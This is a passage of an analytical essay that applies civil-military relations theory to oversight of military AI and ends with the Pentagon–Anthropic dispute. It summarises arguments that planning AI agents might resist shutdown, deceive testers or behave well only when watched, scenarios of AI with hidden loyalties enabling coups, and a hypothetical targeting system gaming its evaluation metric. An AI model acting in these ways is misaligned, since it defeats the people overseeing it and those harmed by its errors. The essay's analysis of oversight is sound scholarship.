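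Ministers often defer to experts without losing control, as when a finance minister accepts the central bank's forecast. Beliakova argues that democracy requires civilians to dominate policymaking, and that they need their own expertise in security and foreign policy to do so. A minister who understands the alternatives and accepts the general's plan is still in control. A minister who has dismissed everyone who could explain the alternatives still has the legal power to reject the plan, but she cannot make an informed decision about it.

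Deference can therefore turn delegation into a prerogative without anyone intending it. Those who delegated the decision keep the legal power to take it back but gradually lose the ability to use that power. This can happen even if the officers never asked for it and are uncomfortable with the result.

### Prerogatives that a machine never claimed

Software in a targeting cell produces names for an officer to approve. It has never disobeyed an order, and it stops if her commander calls a halt, so it scores as low as possible on Stepan's second dimension, resistance. Its prerogatives are still large if nobody examines how it chooses the names.

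Pion-Berlin's scale for promotions fits her case closely. She ratifies a list that the system drew up, an arrangement he graded as high autonomy. If the screen showed three possible targets with the evidence for each, she would be in something like Frei's position, able to choose among candidates but not to decide who became one. The system's autonomy would be lower still if an analyst could reject the whole list, ask why a person was on it and build another from other sources. A promotion list hurts a president most when it leaves out a good general, but a target list does most harm by including the wrong people.

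Stepan's questions about whether legislators monitor new weapons and whether independent civilians review intelligence agencies also apply to military AI. If a parliament examined a targeting system when the army bought it but has heard nothing about later changes to its scoring, the system has a privilege much like that of Chile's defence budget, which Congress could not reduce. Unlike Chile's Congress, the parliament does not know about the limit on its control.

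The comparison between armies and AI fails on motive, because an army assumes that its privileges belong to it and has reasons to defend them. Chile's officers had guaranteed money, secure careers and protection from prosecution, and their allies in Congress blocked reform. A program that ranks telephone records has no career or other interests to protect. Its apparent privileges exist because people gave it the decision, perhaps by cutting the number of analysts or by setting a rate of strikes that leaves no time for checking.

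This makes reform easier in one way, because a ministry can withdraw a ranking program without fearing a mutiny. Any resistance would come from people, such as commanders who rely on the speed of its lists or a supplier that treats its scoring method as a trade secret. An assessor who finds that nobody can question a system should therefore ask who benefits from leaving it unchanged.

Military resistance can also serve as a warning. Alfonsín learned from Argentina's rebellions which reforms the officers would fight, and Brazilians learned something about their government even from Tinoco's remark. A ranking program gives no such sign when its influence grows. Its list looks the same whether a team of analysts checks every name or nobody has checked one for a year. Low contestation suggests at least that an army is content, but with this kind of software one would see low contestation whether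 people controlled it well or not at all.

Beliakova's idea of deference describes the machine better than Stepan's accommodation does. Sarney had reason to fear what officers would do if he challenged them, whereas the people around a targeting system have nothing to fear from it and may stop checking because checking is slow and the system is usually right. Automation bias also makes them less likely to check. MINT's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of the research literature, reports a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that a human in the loop who is flooded with data ends up accepting one recommendation after another.

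Machines might not always be so passive. The same review describes an argument by Cohen and colleagues that AI agents which plan over long periods have incentives to gather resources, resist shutdown and deceive their testers. A system that did these things would be contesting control in roughly Stepan's sense. The argument gives little reason to expect resistance from a program that only ranks names, because it concerns capable planning agents. Even for those agents, though, the absence of open resistance would be weak evidence of control, because Cohen and colleagues also argue that such an agent could recognise a test and behave well during it.

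### When refusal protects the public

Stepan's table classes an army as under "civilian control" if it has few privileges and does not contest the government. An army that would fire on peaceful protesters if the president ordered it to could also fit that category. Soldiers who refused would increase contestation, but most people would welcome their refusal. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does not excuse soldiers for carrying out manifestly unlawful orders, so the law expects some disobedience.

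People have long disputed how much disobedience the military should allow. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* puts Andrew Milburn, who wrote "When Not to Obey Orders", at one end of the dispute. At the other end are those who want soldiers to give up most of their moral discretion to protect the democratic procedure that gives civilians the right to decide. The most extreme form of this view rules out even resigning in protest, since the threat of resignation gives an officer leverage over elected leaders. The article names Richard Kohn as a traditional opponent of Milburn's position and quotes him as allowing the military "no autonomy of any kind" that does not come from civilian institutions.

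The hard cases are orders that look lawful. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer (2025) considers a senior American commander who defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate the public's constitutional liberties. Civilian control and civil rights then conflict, and he finds the law on the commander's duty confused. If she obeys, the public may lose its liberties, but if she refuses, an unelected officer has overruled an elected president on a contested point of law.

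Soldiers' refusal to cooperate, or the prospect of it, has limited what heads of state could do. Pinochet expected to win the plebiscite he called in 1988, but he lost. According to Ormsby, the vote could go ahead partly because some people in the military and on the political right expected a fair contest and would not have tolerated disruption. After President Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 election, he discussed plans for staying in power with the heads of the armed services. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to take part, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup.

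*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), as summarised by MINT, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize and hold a state, even a democracy, by replacing human supporters who might defect with AI systems that would not. The paper describes three ways this could happen. AI systems might be loyal to one person from the start, they might have hidden loyalties that testers find hard to detect, or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

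The argument depends on how many people a usurper still needs. Machines that only rank targets cannot replace the soldiers who guard buildings and drive vehicles. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is an unreliable check even while it lasts, since many soldiers joined the coups in Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Still, a usurper needs enough of them to cooperate and cannot be sure in advance who will. Each task that passes to an obedient machine can reduce that uncertainty, well before machines replace whole armies.

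Under the working definition, a ruler with a perfectly loyal drone force has substantive control even if he has no right to it, because the drones do whatever he decides. The legal limits on a ruler's use of force have relied partly on soldiers who could refuse orders.

One remedy is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide in advance which orders count as unlawful, and the machine would apply that decision even against a president or a general. If the supplier decided, it would hold a veto over the use of force that voters had never given it. If the ruler could change the rule alone, it would protect nobody from him. Requiring several independent offices to approve any change to the rule, or any use of the machines against the public, would restore some of the uncertainty a plotter faces about whether soldiers will obey, but only while those offices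 were willing to refuse.

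## How far do monitoring and punishment keep an agent in line?

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the American political scientist Peter Feaver argues that officers decide whether to obey civilian leaders partly by judging whether disobedience will be noticed and punished. Huntington had relied on officers' professional identity to keep them obedient. Feaver instead borrowed a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee. Civilian leaders delegate the country's defence to the military, choose how closely to watch it and decide whether to punish any disobedience they find.

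### Working and shirking

In Feaver's terms, the military is "working" when it diligently pursues what civilians want and "shirking" when it pursues something else. Even a general who fights a tireless and brilliant campaign is shirking if the president did not want it. In *Civilian Rumsfeld*, a defence of the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, Owens (2003) counts foot-dragging and leaks to the press as shirking, alongside open disobedience.

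Bad advice is harder to identify. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model suits Africa's new democracies, compares a minister to a car owner who cannot tell whether an expensive repair recommended by a mechanic is necessary. Officers who dislike a proposed mission have a reason to overstate the number of troops it needs, and the minister may not know enough to object.

Feaver divides what civilians want into two goals. The functional goal is protection from enemies, which requires the military to do what civilians asked, in the way they asked, with full effort and reasonable competence. The relational goal is for civilians to stay in charge. They must make the key decisions, those decisions must be "substantive rather than nominal", and they must choose which decisions to leave to officers. The military must also avoid undermining civilian authority in the long run. A general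 could meet the functional goal and fail the relational one by winning the war the president asked for while lobbying legislators to limit what the next president can ask.

Feaver assumes that officers want policies that do not waste soldiers' lives and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. He assumes they also want to behave honourably and to run their own affairs without interference. Because officers want this autonomy, civilians can offer it as an incentive.

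### Ways of watching an army

Civilians first decide how much to delegate. They can make most decisions about strategy, operational plans, equipment and rules of engagement themselves, or leave many of them to officers. They can then monitor the military in several ways, some more intrusive than others.

The least intrusive way to keep an agent in line is to build an incentive into the relationship. A company can share its profits with employees, but an army has none to share, so ministers can instead promise lighter supervision to officers who do as they were asked. Screening and selection are the next least intrusive. By controlling who enters the officer corps and who rises in it, civilians learn something about how their future commanders will behave. Feaver thinks it at least plausible that the kind of personality that helps a commander in battle also makes someone a difficult subordinate.

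"Fire alarms" are third parties who watch the army for their own reasons, such as journalists, defence think tanks, conscripts or a rival service. "Police patrols" are inspections that the principal starts, including audits, compulsory reports and public hearings. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) drew this contrast in how Congress oversees the government. The most intrusive measure is to take back delegated authority. Ministers might give a task to the police or an intelligence agency, or begin planning an operation themselves.

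Patrols take staff and time, and as Owens notes, the more resources monitoring requires, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Fire alarms take little effort to run but depend on outsiders noticing a problem and caring enough to report it. Better technology makes monitoring easier, but officers may adapt to it. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that officers who were losing autonomy would bargain tacitly with the president over how many resources to commit to a crisis. So even when a president can follow a battle on a screen, the main bargaining may have taken place earlier, over the size of the force.

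### The arithmetic of compliance

Economists usually assume that punishment follows once the principal detects shirking. Feaver dropped this assumption because generals may be popular and they command armed people. His list of punishments includes closer monitoring, cuts in budgets and privileges, dismissal or forced retirement at a lower rank, and courts martial. It also includes informal measures, from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges of the Soviet officer corps in the 1930s.

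Elected leaders may hesitate to use any of these. Payne (2023) studied the Iraq War and found that civilian leaders used a range of strategies to avoid the political penalty for seeming to go against the military's wishes.

A simplified condition shows how the parts fit together. An agent complies when

p × q × c > g

where p is the chance that the principal detects shirking, q is the chance that the principal then punishes it, c is what the punishment costs the agent, and g is what the agent gains by going its own way. This is a simplification of Feaver's theory, in which both sides anticipate each other's moves and civilians also weigh the cost of monitoring. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real army, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

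Suppose an officer would gain 2 by ignoring a directive and lose 10 if punished, and civilians punish half the shirking they detect. His expected loss once detected is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he complies if the chance of detection exceeds 2/5, or 0.4. He ignores the directive if civilians detect three cases in ten, because his expected loss is then 1.5, but obeys if they detect half, which raises it to 2.5.

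| Situation | Gain (g) | Chance of punishment (q) | Cost (c) | Detection (p) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Civilians afraid to punish | 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Penalty twice as harsh, imposed less often | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Civilians afraid to punish, wider disagreement | 3 | 0.25 | 10 | 1.2 (impossible) |
| Disobedience costs the officer 1 in self-respect | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 |

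Governments can't always replace inspectors with harsher penalties, even though penalties seem cheaper. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites a proof by James Mirrlees that a "burn them in oil" punishment is best in certain principal-agent models, but governments have to fit the punishment to the offence. Doubling the penalty can weaken deterrence if it makes civilians reluctant enough to impose it, as the third row of the table shows.

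According to Owens's account of the book, Feaver used this kind of reasoning to explain why the American military mostly worked rather than shirked during the Cold War, even though civilians and officers disagreed widely. Monitoring was fairly easy, and officers expected punishment because Truman, an unpopular president, had dismissed MacArthur, a popular hero. In the 1990s civilians still monitored intrusively, but the military shirked more because disagreement had grown and officers doubted that Clinton would punish them. In the fourth row of the table, too, no amount of monitoring is enough.

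Owens also writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" in the Clinton years, which is hard to reconcile with intrusive monitoring. He may mean that civilians watched but didn't act on what they saw. The explanation has a weakness too, because researchers cannot observe what officers expected and must partly infer it from their behavior. If an army obeys, they can always conclude that it feared punishment.

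Feaver also thought that punishment works only if the military accepts that civilians have a right to punish it, which would limit his theory to established democracies. *Agency Theory* disagrees and argues that weak governments can get help from outside. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. The African Union suspended Mauritania after a coup in 2005, but this did not reverse the coup.

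### Officers who obey when nobody is watching

Many officers obey because they think they should, not just because they are monitored or fear punishment. Similarly, when economists varied how closely a company monitored its telephone call-centre employees, a substantial proportion did not respond at all, though a significant fraction cheated more when monitoring fell. How employees reacted was related to how they thought their employer treated them in general.

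Feaver replied in 2003 that the model already allows for honour, as one of the things officers want. In the last row of the table, an officer who feels dishonoured by disobedience gains less from it, so civilians need to detect only a fifth of cases. If his loss of self-respect were as large as his gain from disobeying, civilians would not need to watch him at all. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory less distinctive, because a model that counts honour as a preference can explain Huntington's professional officer as well as a calculating one.

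*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain 2020) reviews the work of Lindsay Cohn, who combines the two approaches. Her conditions for strong control include monitoring and punishment, but also a culture of subordination, competent civilian leaders, institutions that support them, and fairly similar preferences on both sides. Two decades after his book, Feaver himself gave norms more weight. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), he wrote that thirty years of American experience had shown their importance, and he urged scholars to work on strengthening the norms that build trust.

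Principled officers can still depart from what civilians wanted. *Principled Agents*, an article on the American services, argues that each service interprets ambiguous policies through its own culture. Officers may then believe they are carrying out a policy faithfully while turning it into something the president would not recognise. Closer monitoring would reveal the difference, but the threat of punishment would do little to prevent it, because the officers did not intend to disobey.

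Clearer instructions might constrain an agent more than monitoring and punishment do. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Harnly (2021) compared disputes between the US Air Force and its civilian principals by how specific, immediate, lasting and enforceable each policy was, since these four features limit an agent's freedom. When the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, Congress banned this in terms that met all four conditions, which left the service little freedom. The Air Force also opposed a separate Space Force and lost, but Congress created the new service in seven short pages that said little about how to build it, so the Air Force had considerable freedom in carrying out the decision.

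### The right to be wrong

Another objection is that officers may know better than the people they obey. Feaver answers that "civilians have the right to be wrong" because voters choose them and not the generals. *Agency Theory* argues that foolish working serves the republic better than enlightened shirking. Officers may argue hard against a bad plan, but they must carry it out once the president has decided.

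In late 2006 President George W. Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq against the advice of his key commanders. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver 2011) uses this decision, known as the surge, to test two schools of thought. "Professional supremacists" mainly want officers to have an adequate voice in wartime and civilians not to mismanage the details. "Civilian supremacists" want well-informed civilians to direct the key decisions even when officers disagree.

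Feaver concluded that the surge supported neither school. Deferring to the commanders would have meant no surge, while overruling them bluntly might have provoked a revolt of the generals that destroyed political support for the surge. He judged that Bush's mixture of the two worked better than either would have alone. His judgement depends on a guess about what the generals would have done, and he had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time.

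### Questioning the generals' advice

Even if civilians have the right to be wrong, they have reason to avoid it. In *Supreme Command*, Eliot Cohen described an "unequal dialogue" in which political leaders and generals argue candidly, sometimes offensively, but the leader always has the final say. He contrasted this with what he called the "normal" theory, in which politicians set the goals and leave operations to the generals. *The Unequal Professional Dialogue* (Connelly, 2010) gives Cohen's three reasons for wanting leaders to probe further: war is political throughout, generals disagree with one another, and an officer's experience of one kind of war may not apply to the next.

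Probing can reveal doubts that monitoring might miss, as in an episode that Connelly describes. Before the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, General René Cogny came to doubt the operation, which he had originally proposed. His staff wrote a hard-hitting analysis, but the memorandum he sent to the theatre commander, General Henri Navarre, raised some problems without seriously challenging the plan. An inspector looking for disobedience would have found none, but a superior who asked Cogny directly whether he still believed in the operation, and made it safe for him to say no, might have learned what the staff already thought.

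Blankshain points out that Cohen selected cases, including those of Lincoln and Churchill, in which civilian interference turned out well. They show that interference does not always harm an army, but not that it usually helps. How civilians question officers also matters. Risa Brooks found that in planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, Rumsfeld's oversight made clear who could authorise what but also narrowed the range of views that reached him. Officers who expect to be punished for unwelcome answers may stop giving them.

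AI could change this dialogue before any machine is allowed to fire a weapon. In *The New Unequal Dialogue*, an openly speculative essay, Echevarria (2020) considers how software that finds patterns in historical data and war games might strengthen military advice. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told senators that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld and his deputy could dismiss this as one man's opinion. Echevarria argues that advice backed by successful predictions would be much harder to overrule, because a politician who rejected it and failed would take the blame. Politicians would keep the last word in law but tacitly defer in practice, so they would have formal control over strategy but little substantive control.

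Echevarria's argument depends on the predictions earning politicians' trust. He cites the West Point football team, which uses analytics to decide when to gamble on a last attempt to advance the ball and succeeded in 85.7 per cent of attempts in 2018 and 66.7 per cent in 2019. Football teams face similar choices every week, so analysts can check whether their advice works. Governments seldom occupy a country, and no two occupations are alike, so a model of occupations may have no comparable record. Echevarria himself warns about over-reliance, poor data and biased algorithms, but politicians might defer to an impressive model whether or not it had earned their trust.

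Civilians could buy their own analytics, but Echevarria expects this would start a kind of arms race and make the company selling the predictions a third party to the dialogue between civilians and the military. A minister with her own model is better placed to ask questions, but she still needs someone who can explain why its results differ from those of the military's model. A general can explain what worries him about a plan, but if he can only report what a model recommends, the minister has to question whoever chose its data and assumptions.

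### When the agent is software

Feaver's definition of shirking fits software well because it does not depend on laziness or motive. A program that finds people who resemble militia members, when the commander wanted people who are militia members, is pursuing the wrong goal, however efficiently it does so. Feaver's idea of a right to be wrong also applies. If a commander lawfully orders a system to hold fire and it fires because it predicts a better result, it has failed the commander even if the prediction was correct.

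The compliance condition fits much less well, because it describes someone who weighs a gain against a risk. A ranking program has no interests, so a mismatch between what its developers trained it to do and what its users want takes the place of the gain. A program trained to reproduce analysts' past choices, for example, will also reproduce their mistakes. Developers can reduce the mismatch with better data and testing, but not with threats.

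None of Feaver's punishments can deter such a program. Developers use rewards and penalties to adjust a program in training, but this works even if the program does not foresee a penalty. Punishment can still deter the people around it, such as the supplier or an official who approved the purchase. Suppose a supplier can save 2 million dollars by skipping tests after an update and would lose 10 million if the ministry cancelled its contract. If the ministry would cancel in half the cases it discovers, its chance of discovering the skipped tests must exceed 0.4 to deter the supplier, as in the officer's case. If the ministry has no other supplier, it might cancel in only a tenth of cases, and then even certain discovery would not be enough.

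Detection still matters with a program, but it can only catch errors, not deter them. An officer who may be inspected at any time has a reason to behave well every time. If he has a hundred chances a month to shirk and inspectors would catch him on half of them, the condition predicts that he will not shirk at all. A program that wrongly identifies a hundred people a month will not become more careful because analysts are checking, so if they catch half the errors before a strike, the other fifty still go through. Finding an error after a strike can help only people later on the list.

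Correction can make up for some of this. MacArthur's dismissal affected other officers only because they drew a lesson from it, whereas engineers who find the cause of an error can correct it in every copy of the program. But a faulty update also spreads to every copy, and a correction may not work, so someone must test the new version.

Milder forms of monitoring also work differently when the agent is a program. Autonomy does not reward a program, although commanders may reasonably give it more freedom after a good record in similar conditions. Testing replaces the screening of candidates, and the seller rather than the candidate has the motive to exaggerate. Inspectors can examine a program every hour without offending it or prompting it to bargain, but the officers who use it may resent having their own decisions recorded.

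These differences matter less for planning agents that can recognise a test, since they might behave well only when they think someone is watching, as a calculating officer might.

Limits that developers build into a system are roughly comparable to an officer's honour, since they apply whether or not anyone is watching. But a fixed rule covers only what its developers described, while an officer's sense of duty can cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Ambiguous policies are also a problem for AI systems, because a trained system fills gaps in its orders from patterns in its data, much as a military service fills them from its own culture. Harnly's point about specific instructions therefore applies to both.

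Civilians and commanders can also take authority back from a system by correcting it, replacing it or switching it off. This carries no risk of mutiny, but they need another way to do the work. If the analysts who used to choose targets have left, withdrawing the program means either stopping the strikes or approving targets without analysis, so a commander may keep using it despite known faults.

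### What the principal is supposed to know

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over how much they can learn from principal-agent models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want and gradually gain influence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this would require enormous "agency rents", the extra gains an agent can get because its principal cannot monitor it perfectly, and that economists' models do not predict rents that large. Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems might accumulate and later use against people's interests. Principal-agent models can help to estimate the rents, but they do not describe what an agent does with them.

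A system may also do something harmful that its users never considered. Principal-agent models offer little reassurance about this, because most assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, even if she cannot see which one it takes. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, has noted that it is easy to write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without knowing that the agent can reach it by a harmful route, and the agent takes that route. He suggests that economists have paid little attention to such models because the conclusion is so obvious, not because such cases cannot happen. Very few models also consider an agent that reasons better than the principal.

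Suppose a ministry judges a targeting system by how many militia members it finds, as confirmed by a second database. The ministry expects the system to get better at recognising fighters. It does not know that the second database copies some entries from the one the system uses, so the system can raise its score by repeating old mistakes. Auditors who check whether analysts followed procedure will find that they did. If the ministry estimates that it detects nine problems in ten, that figure covers only the kinds of problem it thought to look for.

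Feaver made the standard model more realistic by dropping the assumption that punishment is automatic. Applying it to AI also means dropping the assumption about the principal's knowledge, and this changes which monitoring devices are useful. Audits mostly find what auditors know to look for, but fire alarms can work even when nobody in the ministry understands the fault. A neighbour who knows that the man killed in a strike was a teacher can report the mistake without knowing anything about databases, provided that someone in the ministry will listen.

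## Who makes the decisions that shape a military AI system?

A neighbour who reports that a strike killed a teacher needs to reach someone who can act on the report. That might be the office that bought the targeting system, the analysts who chose its data, the company that wrote its software or the officer who approved the strike. The five decision areas that researchers use for armies separate questions that a single verdict would blur, and an assessor can divide up the decisions about an AI system in the same way:

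1. whether to acquire the system, and for which missions
2. what counts as a target, and how much error is tolerable
3. which data, tests and version of the model to use
4. which uses the supplier permits
5. whether to release each weapon
6. who investigates failures and can withdraw the system

For each decision, the assessor asks who has the final say today and whether anyone could take the decision back. The answers are easiest to find for the United States. Poland is a useful comparison because it has only just become a customer of the American company Palantir. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*, the Polish defence ministry signed a five-year contract on 27 November 2026 for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is used to analyse battlefields and help identify targets. The minister put the price at about 300 million dollars.

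### Who decides in the United States and Poland

In the United States the Pentagon chooses which systems to buy and Congress approves the money, but private advisers can influence the choice. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, commissioned Project Meridian to identify future military capabilities. Its co-leaders are Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the panel breaks rules requiring advisory committees to be open and have balanced membership. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records but has not decided the lawsuit. The panel can only recommend, but recommendations can shape a decision by limiting the options, as when a general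 staff gives a president three plans to choose from.

Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that no European company could offer what Maven does. If he is right, his ministry made the final decision but had only one option.

American civilian leaders and commanders decide what counts as a target, within the law of armed conflict, and Pentagon directive 3000.09 assigns responsibilities for autonomous weapons. It is harder to tell who decides how much error is tolerable, because that choice may be hidden in a system setting. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguishes prediction, which AI makes easier, from judgement, which people still have to supply. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

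A targeting score works like the forecast. Suppose a system gives the chance r that a person is a militia member. Let m be the cost that a commander attaches to missing a militia member, and w the cost of killing someone by mistake. A strike seems worthwhile to her only if

r × m > (1 − r) × w

so r must exceed w / (m + w). If she thinks a mistaken killing is nine times as bad as a missed fighter, the cut-off is 0.9. A cut-off of 0.8 implies that it is only four times as bad. A programmer who sets the default at 80 out of 100 has therefore made a moral choice for the commander, unless she knows about the setting and changes it. Real scores are seldom true probabilities, and the law protects civilians in ways this sum ignores, but any cut-off implies some such ratio.

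Private developers choose most of the data used to train a general-purpose model and decide when to release a new version. The Pentagon tests what it buys. For example, its Defense Innovation Unit keeps a list of drones and components it has vetted, as Johansen and Kruck (2025) report in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. In Poland, Kosiniak-Kamysz said that all servers and data would stay with the armed forces, so that the country would "hold all the tools and all the keys". Banner and Backbone replied that owning the servers does not determine who writes and updates the software, and that nobody had independently checked his claim.

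Suppliers may also limit how customers use a product, as Anthropic did in the dispute described below. In the United States, decisions to release a weapon stay in the military chain of command. Nothing in the Polish minister's account suggests that Palantir would take part in such decisions. Whether the person who approves a strike really makes the decision is a separate question.

In the United States, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier, courts can review his decision, and Congress can ask questions. But an executive order now requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress, which may make them more guarded in their answers. Poland's ombudsman has asked the defence ministry how it assesses the privacy risks of working with Palantir. Withdrawing a system is easier for a country that has an alternative. France said in June that its domestic intelligence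 service would replace Palantir with a French supplier, while Poland's defence minister, Kosiniak-Kamysz, has said that he could find no comparable Polish or European product.

### Competence against control

Suppliers influence so many of these decisions because governments need their expertise. Johansen and Kruck, two political scientists in Munich, argue that a state gets the best technology by leaving expert companies free to innovate, but that this freedom makes the companies hard to control. They may put in too little effort, develop something the state does not want, or let a rival state get the technology. Strict rules reduce these risks but also make the companies less useful.

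The article describes four ways for a state to control private experts. They differ in whether the state gives orders or offers incentives, and in whether it relies on its own capacities or on rules for others. Two pressures determine which one policymakers prefer. Rapid technological change makes them want the competence that unrestrained companies offer, and strong competition with other powers makes them want control.

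| Mode of control | What the state does | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | When it prevailed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own research with that of companies | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Relies on voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
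| Hard regulation | Binds companies with strict rules, inspections and sanctions | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI was emerging from a slump. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked alongside universities and companies, with mixed results. Its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative failed to achieve one of its aims, artificial general intelligence.

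Companies took the lead in the 2000s, when the Pentagon offered prizes for driverless vehicles and mostly left companies to regulate themselves. The drawbacks became clear in Future Combat Systems, an army programme to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The army treated Boeing, its main contractor, more like a partner than a supplier, and Pentagon leaders then found the work hard to oversee. The programme was eventually cancelled.

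By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much as China. Officials who feared a new "Sputnik moment" put money into the Pentagon's own laboratories and in 2018 opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But companies were better at attracting talent, and government projects kept changing course. The navy, for instance, planned a semi-autonomous combat drone but ended up with an aircraft for refuelling other planes.

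In the early 2020s the Pentagon turned back to companies because they were producing most of the breakthroughs, including over 70 per cent of the foundation models (large, adaptable AI models) released in 2023. This time the government also imposed tighter rules, such as a ban on exporting AI chips to China.

Party politics explains this sequence poorly. Light regulation lasted from George W. Bush's presidency into Barack Obama's, and centralisation peaked under the Republican Donald Trump. The evidence for Johansen and Kruck's own explanation is also thin. It covers four periods in one country, and they had to judge how strong each pressure was. They class technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, mainly because patenting had levelled off, although DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Their claim that every arrangement disappointed someone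 and so led to the next is more convincing. They doubted that hard regulation would be more stable.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Four months after Johansen and Kruck published their article, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that his company had been the first developer of frontier AI to work on the government's classified networks, where Claude helped with intelligence analysis and simulation. American forces also used Claude in the January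 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that these limits were in the company's contract terms and in safeguards built into the models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove both limits and accept use "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. On 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, he said the company could not "in good conscience accede". In a statement to Fortune (2026) and other outlets, he said the Pentagon's latest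 contract language had made almost no progress on either limit.

Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

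Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two laws. One, in the part of the federal code that governs the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, manipulate it or give it unwanted functions.

In March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to block the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply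 chain risk' designation*.

On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under the first law and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She described the government's record as "slim" and found that the designation was what Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, calls "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements about AI policy.

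On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions and a statement by Anthropic that a potential operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that the act does not require a hostile motive, but Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought it did.

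The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of the model it supplied to agencies after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory issue updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description would apply equally to a rival's model, so replacing Claude would not remove that risk.

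The courts also differed on the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the act requires before an exclusion, but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

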